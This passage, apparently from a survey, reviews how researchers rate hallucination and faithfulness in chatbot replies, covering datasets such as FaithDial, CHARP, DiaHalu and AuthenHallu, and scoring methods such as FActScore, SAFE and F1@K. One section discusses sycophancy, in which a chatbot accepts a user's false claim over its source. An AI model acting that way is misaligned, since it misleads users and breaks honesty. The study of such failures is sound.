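A person wrote the original surfing reply. It is from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one paid worker, the "wizard", has a passage from Wikipedia and chats about its topic with another, the "apprentice". Developers trained chatbots on such collections, assuming that the human replies were worth imitating. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked how faithful the replies were.

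Two students with a background in linguistics rated 200 replies from each of three collections, including CMU-DoG, where workers discuss films, and TopicalChat, where they discuss a range of subjects. The raters used the BEGIN labels with two refinements. They distinguished wholly hallucinated replies from those that mixed supported and unsupported content, and they gave a separate label to "uncooperative" replies, which are faithful but do not respond properly to the other speaker. Their agreement was high, with kappas between 0.83 and 0.89.

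| Human-written replies | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Fully supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 13.2% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 12.7% |

Four crowdworkers then rated 4,000 more human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and judged 74.4% of them wholly or partly hallucinated, compared with the students' 62%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the crowdworkers probably applied the label more readily.

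"Hallucinated" here means only that the document does not support everything in the reply. More than half of the hallucinations in each collection disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. One wizard, whose passage described stories about changing the past, replied that their favorite version of time travel was in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. People often say such things in conversation, and nobody had told the workers to stay within the passage. Other replies added outside facts, but the raters did not check whether those facts were true.

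In the AIS trials, only 15.6% of the human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia passed, whereas the students found about a third supported if uncooperative replies are included. The sampling may explain part of the difference, because Rashkin and colleagues used only replies to turns that contained a question mark. A question such as "have you ever been there?" invites a personal answer that Wikipedia can't support, such as one worker's reply that their parents came from Kentucky. In the same test, a model designed to stay close to its source scored 92.4%.

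The workers were trying to be informative and engaging, and didn't know their replies would be judged for faithfulness, so their poor results on that measure don't show that the model was better at conversation than people. Human conversation is therefore a poor standard for faithfulness, whether as a benchmark or as a set of reference answers. An automatic score that rewards similarity to the human reply will often reward unsupported content.

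The human replies can also be a poor standard for truth. "My parents are from Kentucky" may well be true when a person writes it, but it is false when a chatbot repeats it. Copying the human replies can therefore turn a harmless unsupported addition into a false claim.

Models trained on these conversations also hallucinated, some of them more often than the human speakers. GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies after training on Wizard of Wikipedia, about 19 percentage points more than the people in that dataset. A model called CTRL, which uses control tags to steer replies toward objective and well-supported wording, hallucinated in only 36%. But another 42% of its replies were supported by the passage but uncooperative, often because it had copied large parts of the passage without adapting them to the conversation. In a human-written example of an uncooperative reply, someone who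 can't find a job and is thinking of going back to school asks what the other speaker does, and the other speaker replies with a definition of marketing.

### Does a faithful chatbot have to be a dull one?

FaithDial was an attempt to make replies faithful without that fault. Workers rewrote 84.7% of the wizards' replies in a large sample of Wizard of Wikipedia, removing whatever the passage did not support. They had to paraphrase rather than copy, respond to what the other speaker had said, and say they did not know when the passage did not contain the answer. In a check of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original collection.

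Dziri and colleagues then trained versions of T5, another early language model, on the old and new conversations and had three people rate 200 replies from each. The raters followed the AIS steps. They also scored faithful replies from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness (fitting the previous turn and being helpful) and engagement (moving the conversation forward). The contrastive training in the last row taught the model to distinguish faithful replies from corrupted ones.

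| Model and training data | Hallucinated replies | Cooperativeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| T5 with control tags, Wizard of Wikipedia | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| T5, FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| T5 with control tags, FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| T5 with contrastive training, FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

The control tags reduced hallucination but lowered cooperativeness by about a point with either training set. Better training data improved all three ratings. The trade-off therefore seems to come largely from methods that encourage copying rather than from faithfulness itself.

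The raters scored cooperativeness and engagement only for faithful replies, so the averages in the first row cover fewer than half of that model's replies, and those in the last row cover more than three-quarters. These ratings therefore can't be used to test the usual worry that unfaithful replies are more fun to read.

Results on other sets of conversations were more mixed. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial model hallucinated in 41% of its replies, against 71.4% for a model trained on TopicalChat itself, but it scored lower for cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and engagement (2.20 against 2.56). On CMU-DoG it also hallucinated less and was slightly less cooperative. The paper's text describes it as less engaging there too, but it scores higher in the table, at 2.14 against 1.57. It is therefore plausible that conversation suffers somewhat when a model moves to unfamiliar material. A later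 paper, which introduced a test set called CHARP, also argues that training on FaithDial leads models to neglect the earlier conversation.

### Additions that readers welcome

All of these schemes treat a true, useful addition as a failure. FaithBench, a set of 660 summaries by ten language models, gives raters a way to record that they don't mind. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 people, mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark suspect passages and choose one of three labels:

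- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the source, or an addition that is neither supported nor factual.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- **Questionable:** a case on which reasonable people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

In the museum example, "entry is free on Sundays" would be benign. "1976" is harder to classify because it contradicts the leaflet, which suggests "unwanted", but agrees with the town records, which suggests "benign". In a similar case, where a passage states that water has a smell, Bao and colleagues count "water is odorless" as a hallucination even though it is true, but they don't specify which kind.

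The benign label makes the ratings more useful to someone choosing a model, but they then no longer measure faithfulness alone. To call an addition benign, a rater has to decide whether it is true, and can't do that from the source. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate labels for faithfulness and correctness.

Raters found it hard to agree on benign and questionable cases. For summaries labeled either consistent with the source or unwanted, agreement (alpha) was 0.748. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases were added as a third category. The raters had already discussed their disagreements, which raised these figures. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, although most of the raters were specialists.

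The choice of labels also changes which model ranks best. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with unwanted hallucinations (39.3%, against 44.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fewest with hallucinations of any kind (62.3%, against 65.6% for GPT-4o). Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth on unwanted hallucinations and tied for seventh on the total, because 21.3% of its summaries contained benign additions but nothing worse. These models are more than two years old. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose passages whose summaries automatic hallucination detectors had disagreed about.

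That selection also lowered the detectors' scores. The best F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was about 55%. The best balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad summaries, was 57.65%, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, which include the easy cases. Some of their apparent mistakes may also come from differences of definition, because Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable for this test. A detector that correctly flagged a true but unsupported addition was therefore marked wrong.

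## What must a reply be faithful to in a longer conversation?

A summary has one source, the text it condenses. A reply late in a conversation may have at least four:

- the operator's instructions, which the company running the chatbot writes in advance and users rarely see;
- documents that the user supplies or the chatbot retrieves;
- the user's own statements and requests;
- the chatbot's earlier replies.

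Most rating schemes have fewer categories than this. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues, distinguishes conflicts with the user's input, with what the model has already written and with established knowledge of the world. Input is a broad category. *Drowzee* (2024) divides it into the instructions for a task and the text supplied with them, but a user's passing remark doesn't clearly belong to either. If a rater marks only "input conflict", readers can't tell whether the reply departed from the instructions, the supplied text or a passing remark.

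### When the user is wrong

Suppose the museum's leaflet correctly states that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the operator has told the chatbot to answer from the leaflet. Earlier in the conversation, the chatbot wrongly told the user that the museum opens at ten every day. The user now writes, "I know you're open on Mondays, so when should I come?"

| Reply | Leaflet | User's statement | Chatbot's earlier reply | World |
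|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Come at ten on Monday" | Contradicts | Agrees | Agrees | False |
| "The museum is closed on Mondays" | Agrees | Contradicts | Contradicts | True |
| "Weekday mornings are usually quiet" | Unsupported addition | No conflict | No conflict | Possibly true |

No direct answer can agree with every source. The second reply is clearly the best of the three, especially if the chatbot also admits its earlier mistake, but it contradicts two sources and the first reply contradicts only one. Counting conflicts would therefore put the first reply above the second. Raters need a ranking of sources, like the conflict policy that Liu and colleagues propose, and it probably has to depend on the subject. The leaflet should outrank the user on opening hours, but the user is the better authority on their own name, plans and family.

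*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that a chatbot that accepts a user's mistake may be treating the user's remark as evidence rather than flattering the user. In its experiments, models answered factual multiple-choice questions after a user had stated a false belief. The false belief shifted their answers by a similar amount whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Models also followed the same false claims when they came from other sources. So the chatbot may have said "Come at ten on Monday" because it took the user's remark as evidence. A rater can't tell this from the reply, but can still see that the reply contradicts the leaflet.

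Sometimes no source deserves priority, for instance when the user has given two different dates for the same visit. The long-term memory test in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) includes questions about contradictory statements, where the model should ask which one is correct. Asking this makes no claim that a rater could check against a source, so a rating scheme also needs a way to credit good questions.

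### Copying the document instead of answering

Raters who compare a reply only with the document can miss when it fails to use the rest of the conversation. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, made this criticism of FaithDial, the collection of conversations that workers rewrote to be faithful. They trained a model on FaithDial and then removed the whole conversation from its input, leaving only the document, a passage of a sentence or two. FaithDial's automatic detector, which compares replies with the document alone, flagged 0.3% of the replies as hallucinated when the model had the conversation and 0.0% when it did not, even though the model then had nothing to reply to.

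Ghaddar and colleagues then had professional annotators edit 1,080 FaithDial examples so that the document contained one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one example, the user mentions that their sister is a baker in France and later wonders whether she could work in another country with great opportunities for bakers. According to the document, France has 34,000 bakeries, while Germany has about 10,000 and bread is a significant part of its cuisine. The right reply suggests Germany. A model trained on FaithDial gave the figures for both countries, which is faithful to the document but doesn't answer the question.

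Each example has a hard version, like this one, and an easy version in which the last question contains everything needed ("a different country other than France"). Human raters marked each reply as correct or as one of six types of error. The table gives results on the hard version for Llama-2-7B, a small language model, either trained on FaithDial or shown only three example conversations. It also gives results for the 2022-era ChatGPT, shown three examples.

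| Rating | Llama-2, trained on FaithDial | Llama-2, three examples | ChatGPT, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 13% | 56% |
| Answers the user but adds information not in the document | 0% | 37% | 13% |
| Copies or lightly rewords the whole document, including the irrelevant part | 35% | 9% | 6% |
| Professes ignorance but repeats the document, although the answer is there | 13% | 0% | 3% |
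| Copies or lightly rewords only an irrelevant part | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| Merges facts into a wrong or contradictory claim | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong for another reason, such as severe hallucination | 1% | 32% | 12% |

After training on FaithDial, 54% of Llama-2's replies copied the whole document or only an irrelevant part of it. Most of these would pass a faithfulness check. Although the training introduced this copying, it clearly improved the model overall: it eliminated unsupported additions, nearly eliminated severe hallucinations and doubled the share of correct replies. Two smaller models trained on FaithDial did worse, with 10% and 13% correct.

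Results on the easy version make it less clear that these models ignored the conversation. One of the smaller models, FLAN-base, got only 23% of the easy examples right and copied the whole document 49% of the time in both versions. Ghaddar and colleagues take this as a sign that it ignored even the latest question. It may instead have rarely had to leave facts out during training on FaithDial, because the training documents did not have the added distractions. Either way, its replies depended too little on what the user wanted to know.

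The detector missed the problem and flagged good replies more often than bad ones. It flagged 16.0% of the correct replies that annotators had written for CHARP, but only 0.6% of the hard-version replies from the other small model, GODEL-base. Human raters accepted only 13% of those GODEL-base replies. Ghaddar and colleagues blame the detector's sensitivity to wording that differs from the document. Another probable cause is that the detector reads only the document and not the conversation. It can't find support for "She could try moving to Germany", which depends on what the user wrote about their sister. Some of the flagged replies may therefore be unfaithful to the document alone but faithful to the document and conversation together.

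Three people rated replies to 64 examples from each version. They saw the whole conversation and chose from specific error types, and they agreed very closely, with kappas from 0.88 to 0.97 across models.

### Labels for whole conversations

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, labeled entire conversations of six to ten rounds. They had two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other about general knowledge, tasks such as bookings, everyday life or mathematics. For the knowledge and task conversations, they edited one side to sound like a human user, made sure that side was accurate and rated only the other. Their raters, researchers in linguistics and language processing, used five categories:

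- **Non-factual:** the reply conflicts with facts or mentions things that do not exist.
- **Incoherence:** a speaker contradicts itself or the other speaker, or the reply doesn't suit the context.
- **Irrelevance:** the reply strays from the topic or misreads the question.
- **Overreliance:** the model trusts the context too much and responds seriously to something false or unanswerable.
- **Reasoning error:** any error in the conversations about mathematics.

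"Come at ten on Monday" fits the definition of overreliance well. But the rule for incoherence also covers contradictions between the two speakers. Read literally, it would count "The museum is closed on Mondays" as an error because it corrects the user, so the chatbot would be at fault whether or not it accepted the user's mistake. This matters less where the researchers had made sure that what the user said was accurate, but real users are often wrong.

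The raters found hallucinations in 476 of the 1,103 conversations (43.16%). The rate ranged from 35.71% for tasks to 50.19% for mathematics. Chen and colleagues selected these conversations from about 4,000 they had generated, partly to balance good and bad examples, so the rates don't show how often hallucinations normally occur. They also can't be compared with rates for single replies, because one error makes a whole conversation count as hallucinated. Agreement between the raters (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.8842, but they had discussed and corrected inconsistent labels, which probably raised it.

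Chen and colleagues also report that errors "snowball". In the conversations with hallucinations, the share of rounds that contained an error and came after an earlier error rose as the conversation went on. Part of this rise is unavoidable, since every round after the first error has an error before it. To show that one error causes another, researchers would have to correct the first error in some conversations and compare what happens next.

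Staged conversations also lack the odd and careless questions that people really ask. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) therefore introduces AuthenHallu, a test set built from a public collection of a million real chats. It contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, and excludes groups of questions mainly about stories or computer code. Raters labeled 251 of the 800 question-reply pairs (31.4%) as hallucinated and gave each one category. The replies conflicted with facts in 157 cases, with the user's input in 85 and with the context in only 9.

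The chats date from April to August 2023, and 46% of them came from one small model, Vicuna-13b, so the overall rate is weak evidence about current chatbots. The nine context conflicts also don't show that chatbots rarely contradict themselves, because a chatbot has little earlier conversation to contradict when there are only two exchanges. Ren and colleagues' example of a context conflict is within a single reply, where the algebra for a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball is inconsistent. The DiaHalu raters would probably have called this a reasoning error.

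Agreement was also weaker than for the staged conversations. Three people independently labeled the first 200 conversations, and Fleiss's kappa for whether a reply was hallucinated was 0.591, compared with DiaHalu's 0.8842. The gap may come from messier conversations, from measuring agreement before any discussion, or from unclear categories. One person then labeled the other 200 conversations alone.

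### Is an unanswered question a hallucination?

An example from AuthenHallu suggests that the categories are part of the problem. A user asked how to make amphetamines "as a good person", and the chatbot replied that amphetamine is a synthetic stimulant that people commonly abuse for its effects. The raters labeled the reply an input-conflicting hallucination because it introduced the drug instead of explaining how to make it.

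The reply avoids the question, probably because the model's developers had trained it not to help with drug-making. It contains no obvious falsehood and doesn't contradict anything the user stated. In their instructions for automatic judges, Ren and colleagues explain input conflict as "the model does not answer the question". *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) uses the category similarly, with an example in which a user asks about the letter "t" in "Artificial Intelligence" and the model describes branches of AI research instead. That reply looks like a misunderstanding, whereas the drug reply looks like an unstated refusal.

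Such failures are arguably worth recording, since the user didn't get what they asked for and the chatbot didn't explain why. But if the operator forbids drug recipes, the reply is faithful to the operator's instructions. Taken literally, the definition would count even an open refusal as a hallucination. The "uncooperative" label that Dziri and colleagues used for human conversations fits the drug reply better, because it marks the response as poor without implying that the chatbot made something up.

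The choice could change the headline figure considerably. If all 85 input conflicts were unanswered questions, only 166 of the 800 replies (20.8%) would contain a false claim or a contradiction. The published totals show only that the actual share is between 20.8% and 31.4%.

### Faithfulness to a procedure

Operators' instructions often specify a sequence of steps as well as rules about content. A booking assistant may have to ask for a name, then for an apartment, then check availability. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, use "procedural hallucination" for a conversation that departs from such a sequence even though each reply is fluent and plausible. They describe the intended procedure as a workflow

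*W* = (*S*, *A*, δ, *O*),

where *S* is the set of stages in the conversation, *A* is the set of actions the assistant can take, and *O* is its goal. The function δ gives the next stage from the current one and what the user has just written. Each of their four types of procedural hallucination changes a different part of the workflow. In their example, a user wants to view an apartment and has just given the name Mark.

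| Type | What changes | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|
| No deviation | Nothing | Asks which apartment Mark wants to view |
| Wrong workflow | *S*, *A* and δ | Starts an apartment search and asks for a budget |
| Wrong choice of steps | δ | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| Wrong goal | *O* | Suggests co-living instead |
| Conflicting goal | A rival goal is added to *O* | Asks Mark to confirm his name |

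Burdisso and colleagues treat procedure as independent of factual truth, and asking Mark to confirm his name is tiresome but not false. The two can overlap, though. If the assistant announces a booking it hasn't made, it has skipped a step and told the user something untrue.

To produce deviations at known points, they "forked" conversations as follows:

1. Two copies of the language model Gemma4-31B play the user and the assistant, and the assistant follows the correct workflow to the end.
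2. The researchers run the conversation again with the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so the opening repeats almost word for word.
3. Just before a chosen reply, they give the assistant a hidden instruction to deviate.
4. The conversation continues from there under the new instruction.

If the original conversation has *T* assistant replies, fork *k* comes before reply *t*ₖ = 1 + round((*k* − 1) × *T*/4), for *k* from 1 to 4. With eight replies, the forks come before replies 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each fork has four types of deviation, so each original has 16 altered versions. The 2,134 originals and their altered versions make 36,278 conversations in total.

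The assistant deviates from the original workflow because the researchers tell it to, so it is unfaithful to that workflow but faithful to its latest instruction. The data can therefore show whether people notice a deviation, but not how often chatbots deviate on their own.

Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations with the workflow displayed alongside. They first rated from 0 to 100 how well the assistant followed the steps, without knowing whether or how the researchers had altered the conversation. No volunteer saw two versions of the same original conversation.

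| Where the deviation began | Mean rating, without conflicting goals | Mean rating, all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | 14 | 26 |
| Fork 2 | 19 | 27 |
| Fork 3 | 41 | 47 |
| Fork 4 | 58 | 61 |
| No deviation | 94 | 94 |

Ratings were higher when the conversation deviated from the workflow later. Conflicting goals are a separate case because they leave all the original steps in place, and their ratings rose only from 59 at the first fork to 70 at the last. The volunteers seem to have judged roughly how much of the conversation followed the workflow, much as raters of summaries often treat "faithful" as "mostly faithful". This is a reasonable way to measure how far a conversation strays, but it can understate the seriousness of a late failure. A customer whose booking goes wrong at the final step may end up with no more than a customer whose assistant went wrong at the start.

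After giving this rating, the volunteers read a description of a hidden instruction and decided whether the assistant had carried it out. When the description was correct, they answered "yes" or "partly" for 91% of the altered conversations. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an instruction the assistant had never received. The volunteers accepted only 8% of these false descriptions for unaltered conversations, but 45% for altered ones. Some of the false descriptions partly matched the real deviation, but the result also suggests that noticing a conversation has gone wrong is easier than identifying the fault.

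When volunteers confirmed the correct instruction, they also marked the reply where the deviation began. They chose the right reply in 67% of cases and came within one assistant turn of it in 77%. When they were wrong, they usually marked a reply that came too late. This makes sense because a wrong procedure can begin with the same step as the right one, such as asking for the user's name. A rater who saw only the reply containing that step would have no reason to mark it.

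## How do raters judge whether a reply is true?

A rater checking whether a reply is true usually has to find evidence first, whereas a rater checking faithfulness already has the source. *TRUE* (2022) describes *DialFact* (2021), a test set for fact-checking in conversation, as dividing the work into three parts: deciding whether a reply contains anything verifiable, finding relevant evidence, and deciding whether that evidence supports the reply, refutes it or does neither. With a long reply, someone also has to split the text into claims and combine the verdicts into a score. The choices made at each step can change a reply's score.

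Suppose a user asks about the town museum and the chatbot replies: "The museum opened in 1974, and its first visitor was a baker. It's in an old mill and has two floors, a café and a garden. It's closed on Mondays, and entry is free on Sundays." The reply makes eight claims. The year is false (it should be 1976), no record confirms or contradicts the claim about the baker, and the other six claims are true.

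### Which sentences need a check?

Much of what people write in conversation is small talk or opinion. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, had crowdworkers sort 1,359 sentences from the FaithDial data by answering up to three questions:

1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, it needs no check.
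2. Does it provide new information? If not, it counts as a suggestion or advice and needs no check.
3. Is everything in it the speaker's own opinion, experience, thoughts or feelings? If so, it needs no check. Otherwise it does.

About 60% of the sentences needed no check. Three workers sorted each sentence into one of four groups. All three agreed on 60.0% of the sentences, and two agreed on another 36.9%. The researchers dropped the rest.

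Without a filter like this, a score depends on how raters treat small talk. Chatty replies look more accurate than they are if raters mark "I love museums too!" as true, and worse if raters mark it as unsupported.

The filter also lets some factual claims through unchecked. In one sentence, the speaker says their low back pain tends to get better after a few weeks of rest, and the workers classed this as personal experience. That is reasonable when a person writes it, but a chatbot can't have back pain, and a reader might take the sentence as medical advice. Another sentence states that bamboo is the fastest-growing plant in the world, but the workers classed it as opinion, apparently because the rest of it was a guess. Splitting sentences into separate claims before filtering would avoid this second problem.

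### How small is a claim?

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced what became the standard way of rating long replies claim by claim in *FActScore*. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the web-searching PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and human raters corrected the split. Other raters then compared each fact with English Wikipedia. A reply's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over its replies, excluding refusals.

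Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. But the size of the pieces affects the score. A rater could treat "It's in an old mill and has two floors, a café and a garden" as one claim or as four. If the museum had no garden, the sentence would score 0 out of 1 as a single claim and 3 out of 4 as four claims.

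Claims also have to make sense on their own. A rater can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it refers to. Language models now seem fairly good at writing self-contained claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 machine-split claims and found one that misstated the original reply and 13 (3.2%) that needed more context. Claims that span several sentences are harder to extract. *VeriFact* (2025) argues that the usual methods suit texts with a simple structure, such as biographies, but often miss these claims or extract only part of them.

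### What counts as evidence?

Min and colleagues asked raters whether Wikipedia, chosen as a source that users trust, supported each fact. Strictly, the raters therefore judged faithfulness to Wikipedia as a stand-in for truth. Two raters labeled 10% of the data and agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and both raters were limited by the same gaps in Wikipedia.

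A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. That fact is on Wikipedia's page about the film but not on its page about Flaherty, so it fails a check against Flaherty's page alone.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), an automatic judge that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the reply into claims, rewrites each one so that it stands alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. It then runs several searches for each remaining claim and classifies the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

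*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared human raters with SAFE, the automatic version of FActScore, and the paper's own method, BAFE, which searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and the majority decided whether each fact was true. Agreement between the raters was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.77.

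| Method | Evidence | Agreement with the human majority | Time per reply | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | 0.67 minutes | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.48% | 28.70 minutes | $0.49 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | 7.17 minutes | $0.07 |

FActScore checks whether a Wikipedia page supports a claim, while these raters decided whether the claim was true, so its low figure does not mean that it misjudged 30% of the facts by its own standard. The test also covered only biographies, and the winning method was the researchers' own.

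*VERISCORE* (2024) reports that SAFE's relevance check removed claims that were worth checking, and that both older methods tried to verify every statement, even unverifiable ones. The paper's replacement, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and then searches Google to check them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

When raters search the open web, pages can be unreliable and facts can change. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to control both problems. They collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Raters could use only pages from 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government departments, universities and newspapers. The researchers excluded two fact-checking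 sites, which might have given the verdict away, and PDF files, which would have taken too long to read. They also fixed a date for each verdict, because 46% of the questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, had answers that could change.

This careful checking cost about $7.50 per claim for three raters combined, whereas Min and colleagues paid $4 for an entire biography of 26 to 41 facts, usually with one rater. Health was the largest topic, with 24 of the 85 questions. But the same three workers from a professional annotation company judged claims about medicine, nuclear energy and tax, so their labels are probably best read as careful lay checks rather than expert opinions.

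When several raters search for evidence and only one finds any, a study also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Niwa and colleagues let one verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override any number of "not enough information" verdicts. That seems sensible, because failing to find evidence is only weak evidence that none exists, but it also means that one rater who misreads a page can decide the label.

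### One reply, several scores

The reply about the museum can now get very different scores, although nobody disputes any of the facts.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every claim without support counts against the reply | 6/8 = 75% |
| Raters leave out claims they cannot check | 6/7 = 86% |
| Only claims that the evidence contradicts count against the reply | 7/8 = 88% |
| One false claim condemns the whole reply | Fail |

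On real data the gap can be much larger. Niwa and colleagues' raters found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 impossible to settle from the evidence. Another 175 were opinions or otherwise not open to a factual check. The support rate is 53% if the unsettled claims count as unsupported and 79% if they are excluded. Most of the models that wrote the answers were from 2023 and 2024, so neither figure describes current chatbots.

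FActScore follows the first rule, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean many false statements. When Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they found that only 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were missing from a page that probably would have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, three were raters' mistakes, one was irrelevant and one reflected an inconsistency in Wikipedia itself.

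Facts that raters marked as irrelevant to the biography also lower a system's FActScore. They made up a sizeable share of PerplexityAI's output because it often copied unrelated search results. Its published score is 71.5%, but the label counts suggest it would be roughly 85% if irrelevant facts were excluded.

The strict rule is harsher on long replies. If a model gets 95% of its claims right and its errors are independent, about 66% of its eight-claim replies will be free of errors, but only about 13% of its 40-claim replies will be. The rule may still be right for a medication leaflet, because one wrong dose matters more than 39 correct statements.

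Under all of these rules, a claim counts the same whether or not it answers the user's question. If the question was "When did the museum open?", the reply gets the one important claim wrong but still scores 75% under the first rule. Niwa and colleagues therefore had raters mark whether each claim answered the question directly, and only 25.2% did. Among claims that raters could settle, 21.9% of the direct answers were false, compared with 21.6% of the supplementary claims. Weighting claims by importance would therefore barely have changed the overall error rate in their data, though it could completely change the verdict on an individual reply.

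### Why a shorter reply can score higher

The reply "The museum is closed on Mondays" scores 1 out of 1, which beats the longer reply under every rule, but it may be useless to the person who asked. Refusing to answer can also raise a model's score, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the requests for biographies and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT refused only 0.5% and scored 42.5%. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, cutting ChatGPT's lead by about half. Zero is too harsh for an honest "I don't know", so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts per reply alongside the score.

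Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were supported when they asked for 100 words, and 90.5% when they asked for 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Longer replies may be less accurate because early errors cause later ones, as DiaHalu suggests happens in long conversations. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as the date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.17% supported, against 90.79% with the original first sentence). They conclude that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well and uses ones it knows less well. Comparing the accuracy of a model that writes short replies with one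 that writes long replies therefore partly measures the difference in length.

Some measures add recall, or how much of what a good reply should contain is actually there. SAFE's designers used a score called F1@K. If a reply has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, and *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a good reply, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

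F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is zero if *S* is zero. Take *K* = 6 and leave out the claim about the baker. The long museum reply then has a precision of 6/7 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.92. The reply about Mondays has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/6, which gives 0.29.

The results depend heavily on *K*. Bang and colleagues cite scores for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, of 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64. VeriScore bases *K* on the number of claims models typically make when answering the same kind of question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that this is a poor estimate of what a complete answer would contain, and instead reports precision and the number of supported claims.

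A more basic weakness of F1@K is that it counts all true claims equally, so six trivial facts earn full recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *VeriFact* instead compares replies with a list of facts, some taken from several highly voted answers on Reddit. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from retrieved documents and gives more weight to the important facts. With such a list, the museum reply would lose marks for omitting 1976, no matter how many true facts about the building it included.

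### Marking errors without a fixed source

Raters can also highlight false words without splitting the reply into claims. This is harder when no single document determines what counts as an error. Mu-SHROOM's raters could consult all of Wikipedia, and in the Chinese part of the data they often disagreed about where an error began and ended. One answer listed the films of the director Andrei Konchalovsky, then broke down into nonsense about percentages of white people. Only some raters marked the percent signs and brackets in the nonsense. At least half also marked part of the word for "producer", although Konchalovsky is a producer.

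Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had people correct the answers instead. Forty participants rewrote 150 of the Chinese answers, with four rewrites of each, and the researchers treated every deleted word or character as a hallucination. Half the participants checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, which made no significant difference to how much they deleted.

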